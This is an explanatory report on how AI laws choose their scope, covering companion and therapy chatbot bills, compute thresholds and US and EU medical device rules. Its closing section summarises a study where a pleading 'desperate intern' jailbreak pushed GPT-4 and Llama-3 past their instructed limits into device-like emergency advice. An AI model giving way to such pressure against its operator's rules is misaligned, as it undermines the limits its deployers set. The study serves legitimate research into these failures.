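# Regulating AI by the role it plays or by what it can do: therapy bots, companions and frontier models

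## How a law decides which AI systems it covers

Legislators have taken two broad approaches to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Some write rules for a functional category, a class of products that play the same role for the user, such as therapist or companion. Illinois did this in 2025, when it restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy. Others use capability-based regulation, where the rules apply once the underlying model reaches a certain level of capability. Lawmakers measure capability by tests or by a stand-in such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act contains rules of this kind for the largest models.

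The same software can fall under rules based on its role and rules based on its capabilities. A developer trains a foundation model, a large model for general use, and an operator builds a product on it and offers that product to users. OpenAI does both, since it trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general assistants, chatbots that their makers offer for any task. A companion chatbot, such as one from Character.AI, maintains a personal relationship with its user.

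Every AI law needs a trigger, a fact about the product, the model or the company that makes the rules apply. The term "AI" is a poor trigger. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) compared existing definitions of AI with European and American requirements for legal definitions, and found the definitions vague and so broad that many would cover a program that plays games. Schuett recommended starting from the risk and naming its main causes, such as an application (facial recognition) or a capability (physical interaction with the environment).

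### The main triggers

A law can define the AI systems it covers by their intended use, which is the purpose a maker gives a product. Regulators infer that purpose from claims, labels and design. The GUARD Act, a federal bill in the United States, would cover chatbots that a developer designs or markets to simulate emotional relationships. A law can also define them by observed behaviour, which is what the product does in conversation. New York's companion law lists features such as remembering earlier exchanges and asking unprompted questions about feelings. An ability test covers more products, because it includes any that can play a role, whatever the maker designed or sold them for. Coverage under California's companion law, SB 243, depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs.

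Two triggers for coverage are public availability and number of users. Hawaii's SB 3001, a 2026 bill, covers any chatbot open to the general public, with a long list of exceptions. Utah's HB 286, also a 2026 bill, sets a threshold of one million monthly active users and adds further conditions.

The other triggers concern the model or the company behind it. The best known is training compute. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Another trigger is tested capability, meaning what a model does in an evaluation. The clearest examples are developers' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie stronger security to capability thresholds. Company size is usually a second condition. For example, California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

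Schuett says a definition should be precise and practicable, so that people can easily tell whether a case falls under it. Compute, revenue and user numbers fit these criteria well, but they are only loosely connected to any particular harm. A chatbot's ability to meet someone's social needs is much closer to what worries legislators, but competent lawyers could disagree about whether a given chatbot has it.

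### Two meanings of "capability"

In the debate on companion chatbots, "capability" refers to a product's ability to play a role, in this case meeting a person's social needs. People debating frontier models, the most advanced foundation models, use the word to mean general power, and they ask whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a weapon.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, uses "capability" to mean general power. It groups the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the compute figures that regulators have adopted as a proxy for that power: 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The proposal notes that these rules set out what developers must do as power rises but include little on who may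 obtain that power downstream.

A system can have either property without the other. A small model tuned to act as a devoted girlfriend could pass an ability test even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP. A frontier model that a laboratory runs only for its own research could exceed the compute threshold without anyone using it for companionship. It makes sense to require the girlfriend bot to remind users that they are talking to a machine and refer them to a crisis line, and to require the laboratory to protect its model from theft.

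### Evasion and scope creep

Schuett calls a definition under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should include, and over-inclusive if it includes cases that need no regulation, given the law's objective. With chatbots, under-inclusion typically takes the form of definitional evasion, where a maker leaves a legal category by changing a label, claim or feature while the use and its risks stay the same. The typical form of over-inclusion is scope creep, where a category spreads to products outside the problem that legislators had in mind.

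In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) told the US Food and Drug Administration that many developers deliberately present chatbots as wellness, lifestyle or companionship tools to avoid the rules for medical devices. Motive is hard to establish from outside. But their research at the institute Data & Society also found that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever the developer's label, and this matters more for a legal definition than the developer's motive.

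The evidence on scope creep is so far mostly prediction. Washington State's HB 2225 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, warned that it could reach well beyond companion apps. A customer chatbot might legally count as a "companion" if a company gives it a warm manner and a memory to build brand loyalty.

The choice of trigger affects how often a law misses systems it should cover and how often it covers systems it shouldn't. Suppose the maker of a companion app renames it a mood journal without changing the conversations. A law based on intended use may no longer cover the app. A law based on behaviour would still cover it unless the maker changed the product, perhaps by switching off its memory between sessions. A law based on ability would probably cover the app even after both changes, but it might also cover a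 tutoring program with a friendly tone.

### How American chatbot bills define their subject

US state legislators have tried nearly all of these approaches at once. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on privacy and technology policy, reported that 98 chatbot bills were pending in 34 states early in 2026, along with three federal proposals (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Roughly half of the year's bills dealt with companions. In February 2026, Gluck and Fryc sorted the definitions for the Forum into three tiers and eleven types, ordered from broad to narrow within each tier (*Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, 2026).

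| Tier | Type | What the definition covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Simulates conversation | Any automated system that simulates conversation by text, audio or video; may include old scripted customer-service tools | Vermont H 783, Arizona HB 2737, Massachusetts S 264 |
| Chatbots | Simulates conversation with AI | The same, but only with AI (often "generative AI"); no exclusions | Maine LD 2162, New York S 7263, Nebraska LB 939 |
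| Chatbots | Open-ended behaviour | Systems that produce non-predetermined content and accept open-ended input; most bills exclude narrow-topic systems | Iowa HSB 611, Alabama HB 324, federal S 3062 (GUARD Act) |
| Chatbots | Public-facing | Systems open to the general public; excludes developer tools, embedded features, narrow-topic and business tools, voice assistants and internal systems | Hawaii SB 3001, Nebraska LB 1185, Arizona HB 2311 |
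| Chatbots | Risk and scale | Systems with human-like responses, likely access by minors and at least one million monthly active users | Utah HB 286, Nebraska LB 1083 |
| Companion chatbots | Capability | Systems able to simulate social or relational interaction, however marketed; excludes customer-service bots, video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants | California SB 243, Florida SB 482, Washington SB 5870 |
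| Companion chatbots | Behaviour | Systems that retain information on earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions and sustain personal dialogue; excludes customer service, efficiency and research tools, and internal business use | New York S-3008C, Washington HB 2225, California AB 1064 |
| Companion chatbots | Intent | Systems that a developer designs or markets to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships; most bills exclude narrow-topic systems | GUARD Act, Missouri HB 2032, Virginia SB 796 |
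| Mental health chatbots | AI applied to therapy | Any AI system that provides therapy for which the law requires a licensed professional; no separate definition of "chatbot"; some states add other licensed fields | Illinois HB 1806, West Virginia HB 4770, Rhode Island SB 2197 |
| Mental health chatbots | Purpose | Systems that a maker intentionally designs or modifies to give counselling, therapeutic support or mental health intervention | Alabama HB 324, Oklahoma HB 4083 |
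| Mental health chatbots | Therapy-like interaction and user perception | Systems that simulate a therapist's conversation and also create a reasonable belief that they provide treatment; excludes scripted output and triage tools | Pennsylvania HB 2100, Louisiana SB 5 |

Some bills appear in the table more than once because they define several terms. The GUARD Act, for example, defines "chatbot" broadly and "companion" more narrowly. In the companion tier, Gluck and Fryc use "capability" to mean an ability test, not a measure of a model's general power. The last row adds a separate trigger, the user's reasonable belief, so a disclaimer or a clinical-sounding name could determine whether the law covers a system.

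The exclusions can also be ambiguous. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many bills exempt chatbots "used for customer service" without saying whether that must be the chatbot's primary purpose. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption covers an airline's bot that rebooks flights but will also chat about a passenger's divorce.

### General assistants and emotional use

General assistants are hard to classify under any of these definitions, because their makers offer them for any task but some people use them as a companion or a therapist. Estimates of how many people do so depend heavily on what one counts.

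Use of ChatGPT for therapy or companionship looks small as a share of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied automated classifiers to a representative sample of conversations, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts at 1.5 million. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games or role-play for 0.4%. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* contrasts these figures with the popular idea of AI as therapist and companion.

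Anthropic got a similar result for Claude, which it says it did not design for emotional support. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), researchers took about 4.5 million conversations, removed requests for stories and other content, and used an automated tool to find personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive. They found 131,484, or 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. A law that classifies systems by purpose is hard to apply to these cases, because neither the maker nor the user had planned on a companion.

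The share of messages on a topic can hide differences between users, however. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) classified over 3 million conversations, collected 4,076 survey responses and ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 participants for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Very heavy use correlated with signs of dependence, but the dependence may have come first.

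An independent study found much higher numbers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them, which yielded about 138,000 conversations. A language model then labelled each turn by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. Companion turns made up 14.2% of the total. The share of participants with at least one companion turn in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, while companion turns rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's turns.

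These figures probably overstate companionship among ordinary users. The researchers recruited only people with at least 100 conversations, the labels for these roles were right 72% of the time, and 43.3% of the companion material was roleplay, some of which may be plain fiction. But the gap between the share of messages and the share of people is too wide for these problems alone to explain. A law that classified products by their main use would go by the small share of messages, even if most regular users sometimes treated the product as company.

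Two 2026 follow-up studies measured related kinds of use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed some 38,000, or 6%, as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of these and relationships 12%. The 6% does not show that emotional use has doubled since 2025, because "guidance" includes questions about careers and money. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people make more requests for emotional support.

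OpenAI now regularly publishes data on how people use ChatGPT. The first release drew on 100,000 de-identified conversations and showed work-related messages declining steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). The latest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), extends to September 2026 and has a category for "expressing", where a user shares views or feelings without wanting information or action. The series is of limited help in measuring companionship, because someone who asks ChatGPT how to bear a lonely weekend would presumably count under "asking" instead.

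OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the figures closest to the harms that legislators cite. The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of users, partly overlapping with the first group, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that events this rare are hard to detect and that the estimates may change substantially.

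ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* noted, and OpenAI now has more than a billion. As an illustration only, and not an estimate of present use, take an assistant with exactly one billion weekly users and apply the 0.15% for emotional attachment:

0.0015 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,500,000 people a week.

That group alone would exceed the one-million-user threshold in Utah's HB 286. A companion law that defined products by their main use would cover none of them. A definition broad enough to cover the whole assistant would include them, but it would also impose the same reminders and safeguards on the other 998.5 million users, many of whom only want help with tasks such as writing a cover letter.

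## Medical device software: classification by intended use

Medical device regulators in the United States and the European Union classify products that have both everyday and medical uses mainly by the purpose the maker intends. An app intended to treat insomnia is a medical device, and its maker may need outside approval before selling it. An app intended to help people wind down at bedtime usually is not, even if many of its users have insomnia. These rules are much older than the chatbot laws, so there is some evidence on how makers respond to them.

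### How US law defines a device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for the cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. It is also a device if the maker intends it "to affect the structure or any function of the body". The definition excludes some kinds of software, as well as products that work mainly through chemical action, which are usually drugs.

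This definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated a product is, so an app with four fixed breathing exercises is a device if its maker sells it to treat panic disorder. The definition is also very broad. Sleep is a function of the body, so without further exceptions an app that plays rain sounds at night could arguably qualify.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determines a device's intended use from the maker's "objective intent". Under 21 CFR 801.4, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), evidence of that intent can include the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021, as a markup by the law firm King & Spalding shows.

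The FDA may also infer intent when a company knows that people use its product "for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". But if a device already has the FDA's authorisation or does not need it, the agency will not infer a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device in that way. This exception protects, for example, the maker of a heart monitor that doctors use for an unapproved purpose. It does not mention consumers who treat their own depression with an app that the FDA has never reviewed.

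Under US law, a wellness label does not settle whether software is a medical device. Suppose a company sells a "mood journal" that gives each new user a depression questionnaire and then assigns a twelve-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. The FDA could cite that design as evidence that the company intends to treat depression. However, the agency's policy on wellness products relies mostly on what makers claim about them.

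### The software that Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device: running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying test results, and giving health professionals certain limited support with clinical decisions. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) quotes the full list from section 520(o)(1) of the amended Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

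For mental health apps, the lifestyle exclusion matters most. It applies only if the maker intends the software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and the software has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing, treating, curing or easing a disease or condition. The FDA gives the example of a wearable tracker that encourages people to be active, which meets both conditions. A wearable that reduces arthritis pain fails the second. The exclusion for decision support is of little use to makers of self-help apps, because it covers recommendations to professionals who can check the reasoning behind them.

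The exclusions apply to each function separately. If an app combines a step counter with a treatment for insomnia, only the insomnia treatment is a device. The FDA had chosen not to regulate most wellness software before 2016, and *Genetic database software as medical devices* (2018) describes the Act as turning that policy into law.

### Risk classes and the FDA's three examples

Software that still meets the definition falls into one of three risk classes. *Perspective*, a 2025 article on the regulation of personalised nutrition, summarises the usual requirements. Makers of class I devices, which carry the least risk, only need to register with the FDA. Makers of class II devices may show that their product is equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA has 90 days to review the submission. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as those that sustain life, and normally requires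 full approval based on clinical evidence.

The FDA can also exercise enforcement discretion, which means that it does not intend to enforce the requirements for a product even if it is a device. In its list of regulated functions, the agency says that it concentrates on software that could endanger patients if it failed to work as intended. Because discretion is only a policy, the product is still legally a device, and the agency could start enforcing the rules without a new law.

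At a November 2025 meeting on generative AI in mental health, an FDA official illustrated the system with three apps. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025) presents them in order of increasing risk.

The lowest-risk app gives daily motivational tips "to reduce stress and promote a positive mental outlook". It mentions no disease and encourages a healthy lifestyle, so it meets both conditions of the exclusion and is not a device. The FDA therefore has no authority to review it as one, regardless of the tips' quality.

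The next app helps patients with diagnosed anxiety maintain their coping skills by offering a "Skill of the Day", a behavioural technique they can use when their anxiety rises. Because it is linked to a diagnosed condition, it falls outside the lifestyle exclusion and may well be a device, but the FDA considers the risk low and exercises enforcement discretion.

The FDA does regulate the last app, which provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. It belongs to a class II category, 21 CFR 882.5801, which the FDA created in 2017 when it authorised reSET, a prescription app for substance use disorder. Makers must supply clinical data to validate the therapy as their software delivers it, test the software, and warn patients that the app is not a stand-alone treatment.

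The same breathing exercise could appear in all three apps. The apps differ mostly in who their makers say should use them and why. These statements are a reasonable guide to risk if people use the apps as described, but someone with severe, undiagnosed depression can download the app with motivational tips as easily as anyone else.

### The general wellness policy

The FDA explains how it treats products near the boundary in *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2019 version on January 6, 2026. The maker of a general wellness product must intend it only for general wellness, and the product must pose a low risk to users and others.

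Makers can claim to help with weight, fitness, relaxation, stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function if they do not mention a disease. They may mention a chronic disease only to say that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and the link between lifestyle and the disease must be generally accepted. FDA's *Step 3*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, includes a separate question on whether the claim uses one of these two phrases. If the claim uses neither, the product "may be a device".

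Under the guidance, an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise qualifies if its maker says that this routine, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The same app would not qualify if its maker claimed that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

The legal basis for not regulating a wellness product also varies. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statute excludes software whose only purpose is a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, while the FDA has discretion over whether to regulate physical products with the same purpose. Software with a permitted claim about a disease may also be subject to that discretion.

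The low-risk condition is mainly about physical harm. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that could be dangerous without specific controls, such as a laser. The FDA's examples of products that fail are tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, electrical stimulation of the nervous system and a fitness test that takes blood from a vein. A program that only exchanges text always passes the first two tests. The third is broad enough to include psychological harm. The FDA also advises makers to check whether it already regulates products of the same type, which could count against an app that closely resembles computerised behavioural therapy. But none of the examples involves emotional dependence or a poor response to someone who is suicidal.

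Most of the January 2026 changes concern wearable sensors. According to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026), a 2025 FDA warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, had left companies unsure which claims they could make about measurements such as blood pressure. The revised policy lets non-invasive products estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar values for wellness purposes. Makers must not use the values to guide treatment, and must validate any that resemble clinical readings. The FDA issued the revision without first asking for public comment.

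The revision also allows a wellness product to suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The message must not name a disease, call the result abnormal or recommend a treatment. If the same approach applies to mood scores, an app could say that talking to a professional might help, but not that the user's answers suggest major depression. A maker that wants to stay outside device regulation therefore has a reason to keep its warnings vague.

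Covington notes that the revised policy introduces "a few ambiguities that may be challenging to implement in practice". One apparent conflict is over naming diseases. A new passage rules out products whose labelling, advertising, interface or functions include "references to specific diseases", but the guidance still permits the claim about living well with anxiety. The passage is in the discussion of sensors, so the FDA probably meant it only for products with sensors.

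### Intended purpose in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), like the EU AI Act, uses the term "intended purpose". *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification* (Freyer, Wrona et al., 2024) quotes the main part of the MDR's definition of a medical device, which covers products that a manufacturer intends for the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". Recital 19, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

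Devices need a CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules, before a company can sell them in the EU. Article 2 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional statements and clinical evaluation. It does not list the product's design or the manufacturer's knowledge of actual use, both of which can count as evidence of intended use in the US. On paper, EU law therefore gives more weight to what the manufacturer says about the device.

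Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union show the limits of this approach. Both concern the directive that the MDR replaced, which had a similar definition. In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the company Brain Products asked the German courts to stop its competitor BioSemi from selling ActiveTwo, a system that records human brain activity, without certification as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The directive covered products for investigating "a physiological process", and recording brain activity fits that wording. The Court nevertheless held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, it reasoned, sports equipment that measures bodily functions would need certification for no good reason.

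*Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017) began with a French decree requiring national certification for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, challenged the decree together with Philips France, whose intensive care program already had a CE mark. EU law generally prevents member states from imposing extra requirements on CE-marked devices, so the case depended on whether such software was a medical device. The Court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software never acts in or on the body. When a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

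Under these rulings, a product that measures the body is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, and software can be a medical device even if all it does is process information. A depression screening module could therefore be a medical device even if the rest of the app is a diary.

National authorities coordinate their reading of these rules through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11, revision 1, June 2025) is not legally binding. Under it, a maker first checks whether the software does more with data than store, transmit or search it, then whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and finally whether it has a medical purpose. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) reports that the revision puts more emphasis on a precise statement of intended purpose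 and adds advice on software for preventing disease.

### Rule 11 and the risk matrix

Once software counts as a device in the EU, Rule 11 of the MDR determines its risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

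MDCG applies the rule using a matrix from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR IVDR new guidance* explains that this approach combines how important the software's information is to a health care decision with the patient's condition. The international categories run from I to IV, with IV the most serious. The table also gives the EU class that MDCG matches to each combination.

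| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

Software "drives" clinical management when it guides the next step, for example by deciding which patients need further tests. It "informs" clinical management when it only supplies information about the options. Software that diagnoses a stroke is in category IV, while an app that describes treatment options for a minor condition is in category I.

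The matrix classifies software by what it does as well as by what its maker says, but it applies only once the maker's stated purpose has brought the software within device law, so it doesn't cover wellness apps. Every combination in the matrix leads to EU class IIa or above, where a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices, must assess the software. Makers can declare compliance themselves for most class I devices. Calling an app a wellness product can therefore save its maker a great deal of money.

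The European Commission wants to relax the rule. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 16, 2025) would amend the MDR, and a Commission official said the aim for software was to match classes more closely to clinical risk, RAPS reported. Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie, in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), expects lower classes for some software, which would then no longer need a notified body. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, almost all device software would remain in class IIa or above. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the text as a proposal in March 2026.

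### Do makers use wellness labels to avoid regulation?

Singh, Vecchione and colleagues believe that many chatbot developers do this deliberately. The claim is hard to test because studies of app stores record what makers write, not why. The studies do show that medical promises and medical disclaimers are both common.

Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues (2019), in *Using science to sell apps*, analysed the Apple and Google store descriptions of 73 top-ranked apps for depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, self-harm and substance use. Of these apps, 64% claimed to diagnose a condition or to improve symptoms, mood or self-management, and 27% had a medical disclaimer. The researchers had planned to separate claims about mood from claims about clinical symptoms, but gave up because the descriptions did not make the distinction clear. US wellness policy depends on a very similar distinction.

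Disclaimers were more common in two later samples. *Functionality of Top-Rated Mobile Apps for Depression* (2020) found that 19 of 29 apps stated that they did not replace clinical treatment, but 11 of those 19 did so only in their terms of use. *The Functionality of Mobile Apps for Anxiety* (2021) found such disclaimers in 21 of 36 apps. These statements are weak evidence of evasion, because they may simply be good advice and the FDA requires a similar warning on the computerised therapy it regulates.

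Mixed messages about a product's intended use are more troubling. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023) examined the website of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Woebot's maker called it a "non-prescription medical device" that the FDA had not evaluated, and said it should not replace clinical care. The site also offered "easy-to-use therapeutic solutions" and suggested that Woebot could help when traditional care was unavailable. A careful reader could reconcile these statements, but someone on a waiting list for therapy might not read them that closely.

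A product can also shift towards wellness for innocent reasons. The developers of MYPLAN, an app for people in suicidal crisis, involved users in its design. *User Involvement in Developing the MYPLAN Mobile Phone Safety Plan App* (2019) describes how this led to a strong push to focus on everyday distress instead of suicide prevention, which would make the app useful to more people. The change also made the app less likely to qualify as a medical device, but its purpose had changed along with its description. The researchers raised the possibility of a parallel version that would be a medical device.

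Freyer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on compliance. In July 2023 they selected 69 popular health apps that used game features, such as points and badges, from the app stores of the five most populous EU countries. An expert panel judged that 37 were devices or potential devices, but only seven of these had approval. Including one app whose approval was probably for too low a risk class, 31 were likely or potentially on the market without the approval they needed. Ten of the 37 were in the stores' "Health & Fitness" category, and none of those ten had approval.

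However, these results do not measure how often relabelling succeeds. The panel judged apps largely by their makers' claims, so the 31 apps appeared to break the rules because they made medical claims. An app whose maker had removed every such claim would be among the 32 that the panel classed as non-devices. Those 32 included all eight apps for people with addictions, although reSET, the original US example of a regulated therapy app, also treats a substance use disorder. Some of the eight may only count sober days, and the study cannot show how many people use these apps as treatment.

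Other surveys confirm that users cannot easily tell which apps are medical devices. In *A scoping review on using real-world data to evaluate the effectiveness of mobile health apps*, Gehder, Brückner and colleagues (2026) found 61 apps in published studies and judged that 48 met the EU definition of a device, but they could confirm the regulatory status of only 16 of the 61. *Value in app store metadata and user reviews* (2026) reports that 26 of 1,187 apps related to Parkinson's disease and dementia stated a device certification in their descriptions. Apps that don't provide this information may still be approved, and many may not need approval.

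A company that wants public insurance to pay for its app has a reason to make medical claims and prove them, rather than label the app a wellness product. Guerrieri noted that US health authorities had finalised changes to Medicare payments for FDA-authorised computerised behavioural therapy.

### The case for a test based on claims

Supporters argue that a claims-based test is predictable because a company can find out before launch which statements would bring it under device law. Foley & Lardner reported that the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, defended the agency's approach by saying that "markets want predictability". In *Paranoid Android*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory reviewed all 116 public comments on the FDA's November 2025 meeting and found that some digital health companies supported distinguishing wellness tools from tools that make clinical claims. Clinicians generally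 opposed AI as a substitute for licensed professionals, and clinician groups asked for clearer federal definitions.

The test is less predictable in practice than its supporters suggest. The experts on Freyer and colleagues' panel often disagreed about whether an app was a device. Their agreement score was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.33 for the choice of risk class. Some national authorities in the EU refuse to register any health app in class I, while others accept them. The confusion after the WHOOP letter suggests that US companies have had similar trouble. Still, a company can usually ask a regulator or a lawyer about a sentence in its advertising, and predicting every use that customers might make of its product would be much harder.

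The other argument is that the test spares harmless products. Without some exclusion, the makers of step counters and relaxation music might have to register with the FDA and maintain formal quality systems, which would do little for safety. The US spares such products partly through enforcement discretion. A US expert assessed 63 of the apps in Freyer and colleagues' sample and judged 51 to be devices, a larger share than in the EU, but only seven appeared to lack a required approval. The expert attributed this low number to lighter US procedures for low-risk devices. The US figures rest on one person's judgement, whereas a panel assessed the apps under EU law.

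The FDA also looked for evidence of harm for its 2024 report on the excluded kinds of software. It searched the literature and adverse event reports from July 2022 to July 2024, interviewed experts and invited public comments. It found no direct impact on patient safety from healthy-lifestyle software, and defined a negative impact as a risk leading to a serious event such as death or hospitalisation. This finding supports light regulation of fitness trackers and meditation apps, which were the subject of much of the research it reviewed. It is weaker evidence about apps that people use in a mental health crisis, because makers of excluded software don't have to report adverse events, and the FDA acknowledged that its report may undercount them.

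## General chatbots under medical device law

General assistants can suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments, but their makers do not sell them for that purpose. Under a test based on intended use, these assistants can therefore do the work of a medical device without legally being one. The FDA has so far concentrated on chatbots whose makers openly claim that the product treats patients.

### An experiment on device-like output

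Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could stop a general model from behaving like a device. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They judged the output against FDA guidance on clinical decision support, which is software for health professionals that Congress partly excluded from device law. Under that guidance, such software is still a device if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if it supports decisions in an emergency, when nobody has time to check its reasoning.

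The researchers first told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it therefore had to follow two rules. It could only provide information to support a health professional, and its advice could not "replace or direct a healthcare professional's judgment". They also said that a specific treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency. In a second version of the prompt, they added 48 examples of device and non-device output, copied word for word from the FDA's guidance.

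Each model then received three requests. The first asked for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described one of five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). The third was a jailbreak, a message meant to push the model past its instructions, in which the user wrote as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. The researchers ran each scenario five times, giving 25 responses per model for each request and prompt. The table shows how many of the final responses were device-like.

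| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models followed the rules for preventive care, although in four cases Llama-3 started to give a device-like answer before replacing it with a refusal. In emergencies the models broke the rules, and GPT-4 did so even without the jailbreak. The 48 examples did not help in emergencies, and after the jailbreak Llama-3 broke the rules more often with the examples than without them. However, five repeats of five scenarios are weak evidence for comparing prompts.

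Some of the advice that broke the rules could still have helped the patient. For the opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, which is what a trained bystander should do. Other suggestions, such as intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, were suitable only for clinicians. The researchers judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, but this seems generous to Llama-3, which recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and for the overdose, though it is not a standard treatment for either.

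Device-like output does not make a model a device in law. Weissman and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the models on a task outside their stated use, and against guidance that is not binding. The models are also several generations old, and a newer one might follow the rules better. The FDA has since revised its decision support guidance, on January 6, 2026. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey interviewed an AI researcher who saw two of the new examples as a reversal of the 2022 version.

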